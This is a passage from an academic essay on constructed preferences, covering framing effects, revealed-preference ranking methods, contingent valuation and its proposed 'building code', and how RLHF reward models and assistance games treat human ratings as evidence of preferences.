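When the flats differed in size, the decoy strongly affected choices but had no effect on the rents people offered. When they differed only in location, it affected both by about the same amount. The researchers think that naming a price makes people recall what similar things cost. Size largely determines rent, so remembering other rents keeps their answers stable. Distance to the supermarket has little to do with rent, so memory doesn't help. In another experiment, the researchers gave British participants a figure of either $1.50 or $3 per square foot for rents in an American city. The higher figure raised the median offer for the larger flat from $950 to $1,725 but did not change which flat people chose.

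These findings explain why prices are steadier than choices, but they don't show that prices reflect people's preferences more accurately. Without a decoy, half the participants chose the larger flat, yet 82 per cent offered more rent for it. Someone who hates a long walk might still name a higher rent for the larger flat because larger flats cost more. In another experiment, people chose between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star one 15 minutes away. A third chose the nearer one, but only 2 per cent would pay more to eat there. Their prices were steady partly because participants gave the drive almost no weight when setting them. A person who always named the going rate would never contradict herself, but nobody could learn what she wanted from her answers.

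Participants did not just quote the market, since the rents they offered were well below their own estimates of what the flats would fetch. But prices are steady mainly where a market already gives people some guide to value. The disease problem offers no such guide, because there is no market price for human lives. When the researchers gave it to 203 people and asked half of them what share of its budget a government should spend on each programme, the wording affected budget shares about as much as it affected choices.

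### Ranking options without choosing a frame

An investigator who can't tell which frame reveals a person's true preference can still use her choices across all of them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking option X above option Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, in any frame. If she sometimes chooses each over the other, the options stay unranked.

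Suppose the patient has a further option, a course of drugs, and makes the following choices:

| Treatments on offer | Choice when the doctor counts survivors | Choice when he counts deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, radiation and drugs | Surgery | Radiation |
| Surgery and radiation | Surgery | Radiation |
| Surgery and drugs | Surgery | Surgery |
| Radiation and drugs | Radiation | Radiation |

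She never picks drugs when either of the others is available, so surgery and radiation both rank above drugs. Surgery and radiation stay unranked against each other, because she picks surgery under one wording and radiation under another. Her doctor can rule out drugs without deciding which wording brought out her real view. He would need something other than these choices to recommend one of the other two.

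The rule ranks one treatment above another only if the patient never chooses the second when the first is available, so it can't produce a circular ranking. Suppose it put surgery above radiation, radiation above drugs, and drugs above surgery. If she had to choose one of the three, she would be choosing a treatment ranked below another available one, contradicting the ranking. So the rule can produce a usable ranking even from choices that look chaotic, though it may cover few of the options.

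The weakness of Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that new frames can only remove comparisons. If the patient reads a leaflet with photographs of the operation and then picks drugs over surgery, surgery no longer ranks above drugs. With enough frames, the rule may rank hardly anything. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst set aside choices when there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for example if the patient thought that "survive" meant "be cured". This can restore some comparisons, but the analyst then has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding.

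### Counting the people who do not switch

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck apply a similar idea to groups in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). Their method estimates the preferences of people who would choose the same option in either frame, even when each person sees only one.

In the original disease problem, 72 per cent of students chose the sure programme when the text counted lives saved and 22 per cent when it counted deaths. Assume that the "saved" wording only ever pushes people towards the sure programme. The 22 per cent who chose it despite the "die" wording would then choose it under either wording. The 28 per cent who turned it down despite the "saved" wording would never choose it. The remaining 50 per cent choose according to the wording. Half of the students are therefore consistent, and 22 out of every 50 of them, or 44 per cent, prefer the sure programme.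 In general, if H is the share choosing an option in the frame that favours it and L the share in the other frame, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

L / (L + 1 − H).

This calculation needs four assumptions:

- The two groups of students are alike, which random assignment makes likely.
- The wording affects what people choose without affecting which programme they prefer.
- People who would choose the same programme under both wordings prefer it.
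- The wording never pushes anyone the opposite way.

The estimate depends heavily on the last assumption. If 10 per cent of students chose the sure programme only under the "die" wording, 12 per cent would always choose it and 18 per cent never would, so the estimate would fall from 44 to 40 per cent. If 20 per cent did so, the estimate would fall to 20 per cent.

The assumption can be checked in the unpublished experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, because the same people answered both versions. The share choosing the sure programme fell by 16 points, while about 20 per cent of people switched. This means that about 18 per cent switched in the expected direction and 2 per cent in the other, so the assumption was nearly true in that sample. The table compares the estimates from this experiment, the original one and the willingness-to-pay study, in which half of the 203 people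 stated budget shares instead of choosing.

| Sample | Sure programme, "saved" wording | Sure programme, "die" wording | Always prefer it | Never prefer it | Share of consistent people who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 students | 72% | 22% | 22% | 28% | 44% |
| 203 people online | 71% | 37% | 37% | 29% | 56% |
| Same people, both versions | 71% | 55% | 53% | 27% | 66% |

The estimates differ widely. The 1981 groups had only about 150 students each, so the 44 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. It would be unwise to conclude even that most consistent students preferred the gamble.

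The method gives no direct estimate for the students who switch with the wording. The share of the whole group that prefers the sure programme could be anywhere from 22 per cent, if none of the switchers prefer it, to 72 per cent, if they all do. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck need to know how people's preferences relate to their tendency to switch. An analyst might assume that switchers want the same things as consistent people of similar age and education. That assumption makes sense only if switchers have preferences. If they have none, the 44 per cent figure already describes everyone who has a preference, and there is nothing to estimate for the rest.

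Consistency is also relative to the frames an experimenter has tried. Someone who chooses the sure programme under both of these wordings might switch under another.

### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this line of work in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that economists who try to recover people's true preferences from inconsistent choices picture each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's task is to remove the distortion. They objected that psychology gives no grounds for believing in the inner agent. Attention, memory and feeling produce people's consistent choices as well as their inconsistent ones, and nobody has explained how an agent without these would form preferences.

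One example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever dish they come to first. A customer takes fruit when the fruit is at the front and cake when the cake is. Neither choice need be a mistake. Even if she knows everything relevant about both dishes, can think without limit and has complete self-control, she may still want whichever she sees first. She would then have no false belief or error of reasoning to correct, and her preference would still depend on the order of the dishes.

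This objection affects some of the methods more than others. It applies to Benjamin and colleagues because they assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without cognitive error. If the objection is right, two people who started from the same values might deliberate without error and end up with different preferences. It also applies to Goldin and Reck when they infer the preferences of switchers from those of consistent people. It doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which describes what people choose without assuming an inner preference, but it does apply once they start setting choices aside as mistakes.

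The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that economists can attribute a hidden, stable preference to someone without believing that it literally exists. He describes such a preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to her. He adds that the account is of little use unless there is some way to learn about it from behaviour. Benjamin and colleagues cite Hausman's view in their own defence and offer their reconsideration procedure as one such way. On this view, the person judges whether the account fits, but she might affirm one account after one course of reflection and a different one after another.

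Bernheim answers that economists can identify some mistakes without supposing an inner agent. He has accepted that people may form their judgements only when a choice calls for them, and would discard only the choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options. With Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi, he asked people to value pairs of investments that differed only in description, such as $10 growing at 6 per cent a day for 15 days, compounded daily, and a payment of $24 in 15 days. Anyone who values these very differently has misjudged how interest accumulates, whatever she wants to do with the money.

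This answer works best when the facts also supply the correct value. A saver who learns how compound interest works can see that the first investment also pays about $24 and correct her valuation of it. A patient who learns that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths can see that her two answers concerned the same operation, but she still has to decide whether to have it.

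## The proposed building code for eliciting preferences

When nobody can tell which of a patient's two answers is real, her doctor can still ask whether she reached either answer soundly. She may have misread a figure, or ignored the recovery time because nobody mentioned it. In 1999 three researchers proposed rules for avoiding such faults and called them a building code. The idea came from environmental economics, where governments needed to put a monetary value on clean lakes and rare birds.

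### Pricing what nobody sells

Contingent valuation is a survey method in which people say how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as cleaner air. Economists had used it for about 25 years when *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) reviewed it. The method became more prominent in 1989, when a US appeals court ruled on how to calculate what polluters owe for damaging natural resources. The court gave the values people state in surveys equal standing with values inferred from their behaviour. It also accepted that a place can have value for people who never use it, so survey answers could increase the amount a polluter owed.

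Regulators also needed the method. The Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop, records an official's remark that for many environmental goods there was no other way to assess the benefits.

The answers often looked odd. In a 1990 survey by Irwin and colleagues, 35 per cent of respondents refused to name a sum for better air quality or said they would pay nothing, although they valued it highly on other scales. Irwin's team also produced the preference reversals between cleaner air and a better computer. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that residents of Toronto would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in a small area of Ontario as in the whole province.

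Gregory and his co-authors placed goods on a scale by how much experience people have with them in markets. Groceries are at one end, where a price expresses a preference fairly well, followed by cars and homes. Wilderness and endangered species are at the other end. Gregory and his co-authors thought that people care a great deal about these without valuing them in money, and that the link between value and money may not exist there.

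An experiment that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1979 supports this. They asked people how many times worse for society a death from each of 34 causes was than a standard loss, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. The average answer for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second. Taken literally, the first group valued the death at about $910,000 and the second at about $8,900. Yet the groups' averages for the 34 causes correlated at 0.94. Like the students who were sure that the rare wine was worth more than the average one, people agreed about which deaths were worse but seemed to have no dollar values in mind. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that the result may have other explanations.

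### The surveyor as architect

If people do not already have a price in mind, a survey cannot uncover one. Gregory and colleagues concluded that survey designers should work like architects, who help to build something and must be able to defend the design, rather than like archaeologists, who try to uncover what is there without disturbing it. On this view, a good survey is partly a tutorial, because people form a value while they answer it.

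They set out five requirements for such a survey:

- It should cover all the different ways in which the good matters to people.
- It should give people little reason to refuse to answer.
- It should leave out considerations that the decision excludes. People may want a company they detest to pay more for the same spill, for example, but the law on damages ignores who caused it.
- It should leave the science to experts, so that respondents need to judge only what matters to them.
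- It should ask the question that needs an answer. When a factory has polluted a lake, asking local people what they would pay to clean it up is the wrong question, because the factory has to pay.

To meet these requirements they turned to multiattribute utility theory, which splits a complicated value into parts, scores each part and adds up the scores. In their example, a pollutant is dumped into Lake Michigan, and experts describe the lake before and after the damage. The analyst shows these descriptions to between three and ten groups of three to seven people, such as members of an environmental organisation or the local chamber of commerce, and asks what matters to them about the difference. Dead fish might mean an ugly beach to one group and lost jobs to another. The analyst arranges the replies as a tree, with broad concerns such as scenic beauty at the top and measurable quantities,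 such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach, at the bottom.

Each group then scores every measure from 0 to 100 over a fixed range of outcomes and says how much the full range of one measure matters compared with the full range of another. The analyst checks that the answers are consistent. For example, someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C. The analyst also has to check that the value of each measure does not depend on the level of the others, because the weighted scores can be added up only if that is true.

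The analyst still has to convert points into dollars. Suppose the damage comes to 90 points, 20 of them for lost fishing income, and the fishing firms lost $4 million. Each point is then worth $200,000, and the total damage is $18 million. Suppose another 10 points are for a fall in house prices, which comes to $3 million. If the analyst bases the conversion on house prices instead, each point is worth $300,000 and the total is $27 million. Gregory and colleagues recommend making the conversion at several places in the calculation, which would reveal such a gap. The analyst also varies the scores and weights to see how much the total changes.

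With this method, people don't have to name a price for a lake. But the conversion to dollars assumes that a group that gave lost fishing 20 points out of 90 was judging a loss of about $4 million. In the 1979 experiment, people's ratios hardly changed when the sum of money behind them changed a hundredfold.

### What the 1999 code contains

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extended the architect's approach from environmental surveys to measuring preferences in general. Julie Hewitt, an EPA economist who discussed the article at the workshop, said that it divided construction into eight stages and listed several problems and remedies for each. The goal is a well-constructed preference, which, according to *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002), rests on "thorough processing of information (reason and reflection)".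 The person's reasoning should also be open to view, and the effort should match the importance of the question.

The table gives three faults that the 1999 code addresses and two that Gregory and colleagues' method addresses, with an example of each rule.

| Fault | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Considering one thing in isolation | Have people consider other uses for the same money | Someone puts a price on protecting salmon before pricing the protection of birds |
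| Avoiding trade-offs | Ask about the full range of each attribute, and tell people what their answers imply | A tenant learns how much extra rent she has implied she would pay for a shorter commute |
| Missing or misreading information | Check that people have taken it in | A respondent says what a programme would do before pricing it |
| Leaving out things that matter | Ask the people affected what matters before describing the options | Residents list what a polluted lake has cost them |
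| Giving answers that conflict, or a total that hangs on one shaky judgement | Check answers against each other, and vary them to see what changes | An analyst recalculates the damage with a lower weight on scenery |

People often avoid trade-offs, as they did when they chose the Israeli safety programme that saved more lives without working out what each life cost. Carenini and Poole describe a technique called swing weights as the traditional remedy. Suppose a tenant is looking at flats with rents from £900 to £1,200 a month and commutes from 10 to 40 minutes. The interviewer asks her to imagine a flat with the highest rent and the longest commute, and to say which she would rather change from worst to best. She picks the rent, and that change gets 100 points. She then decides that cutting the commute from 40 minutes to 10 is worth half as much, so it gets 50.

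These answers imply a price for commuting time. If saving £300 a month is worth 100 points, then the 50 points she gave to a commute 30 minutes shorter are worth £150 a month, or £5 a month for each minute. The interviewer tells her this and asks whether she would really pay £50 more a month for a flat 10 minutes nearer to work. If she would not, she changes her points.

Asking her how important rent is without mentioning the range would work less well. Suppose all the flats cost between £1,150 and £1,200, and she still says that rent is twice as important as the commute. She has implied that she would pay only £25 to save 30 minutes. Her general opinion about rent and commuting has not changed, but the implied price of her time has fallen by five-sixths because the flats on the list are different.

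### Helping someone decide or predicting what they will do

Payne and colleagues held that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design, which means helping a person reach a good decision, or prediction, which means forecasting what people will do. To predict how many pushchairs of each kind a shop will sell, a researcher should reproduce the faults in how its customers choose. If they compare pushchairs in a hurry, in front of a display that makes one model stand out, the study should include the hurry and the display. A researcher who makes people reflect carefully will learn what they would buy after reflecting, which may differ from what they buy in the shop. A parent who wants help choosing a pushchair needs the hurry and the display removed.

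Carenini and Poole applied this distinction to computer programs that infer preferences from behaviour. People often choose by elimination. They start with the attribute they care about most, drop every option that falls short on it, and go on to the next attribute until one option is left. A program that records a tenant rejecting every flat more than 20 minutes from work could predict her next search well. But she might still accept a 25-minute commute at half the rent, because she never compared the two. Carenini and Poole suggest that a program meant for design should first work out which strategy she is using. If she is eliminating options, it can learn how she orders the attributes without assuming that no saving in rent would make up for a longer commute.

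Carenini and Poole also questioned a popular way to shorten the interview, in which a program matches the user to a group of people with similar preferences and asks only a few more questions. The resulting description may be accurate, in the sense that a full interview would have produced the same one. But without the full interview, the user has not formed the preferences that the program attributes to her, so she may not understand advice based on them or see any reason to accept it. They thought that a good explanation of the advice might make up for some of the missing questions, but left the problem open.

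The purpose of a contingent valuation survey is sometimes unclear. If it is meant to predict a public vote, Gregory and colleagues would include everything that affects how people vote, including anger at the polluter. If it is meant to set damages, it must exclude that anger. John Horowitz, an economist who also spoke at the workshop, wanted surveys to resemble the choices a democracy actually faces, rather than elaborate tutorials or opinion polls. One example is a yes-or-no vote on a conservation policy that would cost each household $28 a year.

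### Trying out the rules

Payne and his colleagues tested the rule about considering other uses for the money. They asked people what they would pay for each of five programmes: clearer air at the Grand Canyon, protection for migratory birds, protection for salmon, oil spill prevention, and the return of the red wolf to the Great Smoky Mountains. Participants knew from the start that there would be five programmes, received information about each, and valued them in random order.

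People who saw a programme first offered much more for it than people who saw it later in the list. Almost all the drop came between the first position and the second. Being told about the other programmes was not enough to make people take account of them, but putting a price on one was. Payne therefore suggested that surveyors ask people to value something else before the good being studied.

A surveyor who follows this advice has to choose a warm-up question, and that choice also affects the answers. People who valued oil spills first and wolves second later offered much more for clean air, birds and salmon than people who valued them in the reverse order. Payne attributed this to anchoring on the first figure. A warm-up question removes the extra money that people offer for whatever comes first, but it doesn't remove the anchoring.

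Oil spills ranked highest however the researchers asked. Questions about how important or serious each problem was distinguished between programmes better than prices did. Payne raised the possibility that people can supply only attitudes, and that researchers should convert these into dollars by a separate method.

Carlson and Bond reported in *Management Science* in 2006 that people who saw the attribute levels before evaluating any options were less influenced by the context in which the options appeared. This makes sense if people otherwise judge options against the first ones they see. A tenant who already knows that commutes in the city run from 10 to 40 minutes has less need to judge a 15-minute commute by comparing it with the next flat on the list.

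Another rule is to have people list their goals before they look at options. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people do this unaided. In three studies, participants who listed their objectives for an important decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant. They rated the missing objectives as almost as important as the ones they had listed. This is a good reason to show people a list, but it does not prove that they already held the extra objectives. Someone who reads "time with my family" on a list of reasons for choosing a job may remember that she cares about it, or may begin to weigh it in this decision because the list suggested it.

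Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, tried to apply the code with two managers of oyster habitat. They suspected that decision-makers make errors partly because the analyst's questions are unfamiliar, so they taught the managers the method before using it. The managers first practised on tasks unrelated to oysters, using values the researchers supplied. They then applied the same techniques to a familiar decision of their own, and finally to the oyster problem. Their weights for that problem appeared to be free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important attribute too much weight when choosing.

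Two people are too few to show that the training works in general, but it does address a confusion that affects many experiments in this field. A US research project listed on Grantome, a database of funded research, was also to include a field test on oysters, in the fisheries of North Carolina. The grant description distinguishes learning what one prefers in a new area from learning how to answer an analyst's questions. A manager whose answers settle down over an afternoon may have done either. By teaching the method on unrelated problems first, Anderson and Clemen could reduce how much of the second kind of learning got mixed up with the first.

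### Codes already in use

Doctors and economists have written detailed standards for asking people about their preferences, although they do not call these standards building codes for constructed preferences.

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for someone facing a medical decision. In 2006 an international collaboration of researchers, clinicians and patients published a checklist for them. Under the checklist, an aid should describe the good and bad features of each option in equal detail and give chances in both positive and negative terms, such as the rates of survival and of death. It should also include questions about which features matter most to the patient.

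The 2024 edition of the Cochrane review of patient decision aids, led by Dawn Stacey, pooled 209 studies with 107,698 participants. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than patients who received usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and about 1.75 times as likely to choose care that matched their informed values.

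The gain in knowledge is solid evidence, because a question about a survival rate has a right answer. The match between values and choices is harder to interpret. If researchers ask about a patient's values only after she uses the aid, they can't tell whether she found the treatment that suits her or adjusted her values to fit the treatment she was leaning towards, like the students who gave less weight to the drawbacks of the job they chose. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording her values before she sees the aid, if she has any at that stage.

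The checklist only partly reflects the view that preferences are constructed. Under it, a good aid should shape patients' beliefs about the facts but make their values clear, which suggests that the values already exist. Its rule about giving both rates doesn't specify which should come first.

For environmental surveys, the nearest thing to a code is *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, which Robert Johnston, Kevin Boyle and colleagues published in 2017. It updates the recommendations that a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration made in 1993. A surveyor who expects people to construct their preferences as they answer could follow much of its advice, such as describing precisely what would change and testing the questions on small groups first.

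The guidance also emphasises incentives, which the behavioural researchers had said less about. At the 2000 workshop, Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina set two conditions for a survey answer to tell economists anything about preferences. The respondent must think her answer could influence a decision, and must care what the decision is. If either condition fails, every answer has the same result for her, and economic theory cannot predict which one she will give.

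Horowitz showed how easily a survey can go wrong on this point even when respondents take it seriously. To estimate the average value of a policy, researchers have to quote different costs to different people. Suppose a respondent values protecting owls at $24 a year and knows that it would really cost $20. If she is asked whether she would vote for it at $28, her honest answer is no, but she has reason to say yes because a yes raises the estimated average and makes the policy more likely. Horowitz proposed that the agency use only the answers given at the true cost and check whether at least half of them were yes. Careful reflection would not fix the problem, because the respondent already understands the question and her own wishes.

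The 2017 guidance judges a survey by its validity, meaning how free its estimates are of bias. A biased estimate misses the true value, so the guidance assumes that a true value exists. This is closer to the archaeologist's view than the architect's, and a surveyor who followed the guidance would treat the anchoring in Payne's five programmes as an error to remove. The guidance offers little help if no value remains once the error is gone.

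### Checking a preference without a true value

Builders can test a wall by loading it until it fails. Gregory and colleagues considered how to test a survey in a similar way. The most direct test compares the survey's results with something already known to be accurate. Economists use the market price for ordinary goods, but people need contingent valuation for goods that have no market. Indirect comparisons were mildly encouraging, since different methods of valuing the same resource gave results that agreed to within about 50 per cent. However, the gap between buying and selling prices was far larger than economic theory predicts.

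They concluded that for goods like these, the monetary value does not exist until someone asks for it. An answer therefore cannot be checked against a true value, so they proposed judging the process by their five requirements instead.

This leaves the code open to the complaint that there is no true answer for its rules to find. In discussing the five programmes, Hewitt found it reassuring that people offered less once they had thought about alternatives, but asked whether that made the later prices closer to the truth. A defender of the code can reply that the later prices are preferable whether or not a true price exists, because people gave them with more of the relevant considerations in mind. This is a reason to prefer a careful survey to a careless one, but it does not help anyone choose between two careful surveys, where one group started with oil spills, another started with wolves,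 and both thought about alternatives.

Hewitt also disputed that one of the faults listed in the code is a fault. People often offer less for two programmes together than the sum of what they offer for each alone, which Payne and his co-authors attributed to looking at one programme at a time. She pointed out that someone might reasonably value one programme at $10, another at $15 and the pair at $22, because they expect a discount for buying both. The rules therefore contain judgements about what sensible people should want, and a survey designer can mistake a reasonable answer for a defect. Hewitt was uneasy about the article's idea, borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that not all expressions of preference deserve equal weight. She had heard too many surveyors say they dropped a question because the answers made no sense.

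### Who writes the rules

Whoever decides how people should construct their preferences influences the result. Hewitt concluded from Payne's experiment that an agency should ask about other programmes first if it wants a low figure, but not if it wants a high one. Horowitz thought the implications for environmental policy were devastating, because the choice of which problem to value could matter more than anything the survey found.

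Horowitz's remedy was to have scientists, rather than the surveyor, set the order of questions. A panel of ecologists, economists and other scientists would decide which environmental problem society should tackle first with, say, $100 million. Surveys would then ask the public to vote yes or no on the programmes one at a time, starting with the panel's first choice. Carson doubted that anything like this would happen, since politicians have no interest in letting analysts decide the order of public debate. The plan would also give the surveyor's power over the order to the panel without reducing it.

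Gregory and colleagues proposed a method in which the people affected list the features of a lake that are worth mentioning. They argued that in a conventional survey, the experts who write the questionnaire make that choice. The analyst still has a good deal of influence in the new method. When groups end up with different totals, the analyst can ask each one whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer together. Some groups may change their scores because they see a mistake, and others because an expert has asked them again. The method also relies on fewer than 100 people, while an ordinary survey has hundreds or thousands.

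Another difficulty is that a few dozen people who have spent days considering a lake may end up with views that their neighbours, who have not, do not share and cannot follow. Carenini and Poole, writing about advice from a computer, noted that Schwarz (1999) had raised a similar concern about public policy in *Defensible Preferences and the Public*. An agency could try to explain the reasoning to everyone else, as they suggest a program should explain its advice. But the neighbours would then be forming their own preferences from that explanation, so whoever wrote it would also have to follow the code.

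A surveyor who adopts no rules still influences the answers, because questions have to come in some order and a price has to be in some currency. Published rules at least let an opponent object to the order or rerun the survey with a different one.

Respondents may also have views about the conditions in which they want to decide. Horowitz told of a student who said his answer to a valuation question would depend on the day, because some days he felt rich and some days poor. His professor replied that a good random sample would contain the right mix of both moods. The student said he wanted to make such decisions only when he felt rich. Horowitz recommended telling people about a survey in advance so they could prepare and discuss it with friends.

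## AI systems that treat answers as evidence of an existing preference

Like the 2017 guidance on environmental surveys, most methods for fitting AI systems to people's wishes assume that there is a true value to find. They treat a person's answer as evidence of a preference she already had, and the system has to infer that preference from the answer.

Reward models apply this idea to judgements that developers collect from many people before releasing a system. Assistance games apply it to a system that learns about a single principal while working for her.

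### Turning comparisons into scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show raters a prompt with two replies and ask them to pick the better one. They fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the AI system to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each reply a score, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to choices:

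P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If A is one point ahead, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it is three points ahead, 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every score does not change these chances.

For each choice a rater makes, the training program computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model scored A one point above B, for example, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

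In this formula, a reply's score does not depend on how raters are asked about it. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that developers also treat judgements from different raters, wordings and settings as interchangeable, and so consider one judgement per pair enough. A 73 per cent preference for A can therefore describe a single rater who wavers, or a group in which 73 per cent would always choose A and the rest would always choose B.

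### Questions in an assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, which only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine treats the preferences as fixed but unknown to it. It starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as the person acts and answers questions.

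An assistant that is unsure what a person prefers has a reason to ask. Suppose it has to book either surgery or radiation for a patient. Booking the treatment she prefers is worth 10 points, and booking the other is worth nothing. Asking her takes time worth 1 point, and her answer matches her preference nine times in ten. If the assistant thinks she is equally likely to prefer either treatment, booking at once is worth 5 points on average, while asking first and booking what she says is worth 9 − 1 = 8.

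If the assistant is already 95 per cent sure that she prefers surgery, there is no point in asking. Even if she said "radiation", there would still be a 68 per cent chance that she preferred surgery, because she would be more likely to have answered wrongly than to prefer radiation. The assistant would therefore book surgery whatever she said. It should ask only when the answer could change what it does. It should also take notice if she cancels the booking, because that too is evidence about what she wants.

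### What inference does well

Inferring a preference from someone's answer works best when one reply is plainly better than the other, for example when one answers the question and the other repeats it. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should avoid training AI systems on observed human behaviour where they can. But it accepts that the method has let smaller, cheaper models do well on clearly defined tasks such as summarising text.

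Random mistakes also do little harm to the ranking. Suppose raters choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, and someone then swaps 30 per cent of the recorded choices at random. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent, so A still ranks higher. The gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49 and disappears only when the swaps reach 50 per cent.

Wu tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the roughly 160,000 comparisons in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. With a tenth of them swapped, the smaller of two reward models agreed with the raters on new pairs only 0.9 percentage points less often. But the gap between its scores for the two answers halved when about 16 per cent were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33 per cent. A developer who checked only how often the model agreed with raters could miss the damage.

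When mistakes are not random, researchers can use a more detailed model of error. They can estimate how reliable each rater is, or give each reply a range of scores instead of one, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did in 2024. Wu lists several newer methods, including one from 2026 by Xu and colleagues, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the pair of replies being compared. Economists who explain odd answers by noise or complexity reason similarly. According to Wu, all these methods assume that researchers can identify the pattern of errors and correct for it.

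People may also answer accurately but by a different rule from the one the developers assumed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving game in which each move costs a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. A rater compares two short clips, one in which the car collects more points and one in which it makes better decisions for reaching the goal. A rater who adds up points prefers the first, and a rater who judges decisions prefers the second. Both want the same things from the game, but a system that assumes the wrong rule will draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

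The researchers tried to get raters to answer according to a chosen rule by showing them the relevant quantities, training them to apply the rule, or rewording the question. The first two methods brought answers close to the rule, but rewording helped only in some settings. In one follow-up, people trained on one game did not apply one of the rules in a new game, perhaps because they were tired.

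This resembles the building code, except that its rules are designed to fit the learning program's assumptions rather than to help the person think well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people express a fixed set of values. That is plausible in a game, where the designer decides what a coin is worth, but less plausible for a patient, because nobody has fixed in advance what a month of good health is worth to them.

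### Ratings that may have no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an article for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that researchers have refined ways of combining ratings without first asking whether the ratings express preferences. They start from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Later researchers suggested that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

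Converse's finding has met the same objection as preference reversals. In 1975 another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who did have firm views.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each. They used these types to classify 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different marks to the same reply.

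| Type | What lies behind the rating | What developers should do | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Leave it out or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
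| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | Train on it, and respect differences between people | 1 |

The cases come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they were not shown.

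Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9 per cent of pairs (136 of 683) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of her pairs.

The 19.9 per cent includes pairs in which people gave different marks to replies that differed at least slightly, which they may have had good reason to do. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65. In a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, reported in an appendix, 54.9 per cent were inconsistent. Many of those pairs may be different models' replies to the same prompt, since PRISM showed people up to four models' replies to each opening message.

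The 44 cases were those left after requiring the model, as well as the prompt and reply, to be the same. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first a non-attitude, because nobody could plausibly hold such varied views of a greeting. They call the second a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

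The 44 cases include only those where the marks differed by at least 15 points, so they can't show how often people rate the same reply inconsistently, or what share of all ratings are non-attitudes, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They also assigned the types partly from the content, without asking the raters what they had been thinking. They classified all 18 cases about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, as well as 7 of the 8 about facts, but none of the other 18. They take this pattern as support for the four types, but it largely follows from how they sorted the cases.

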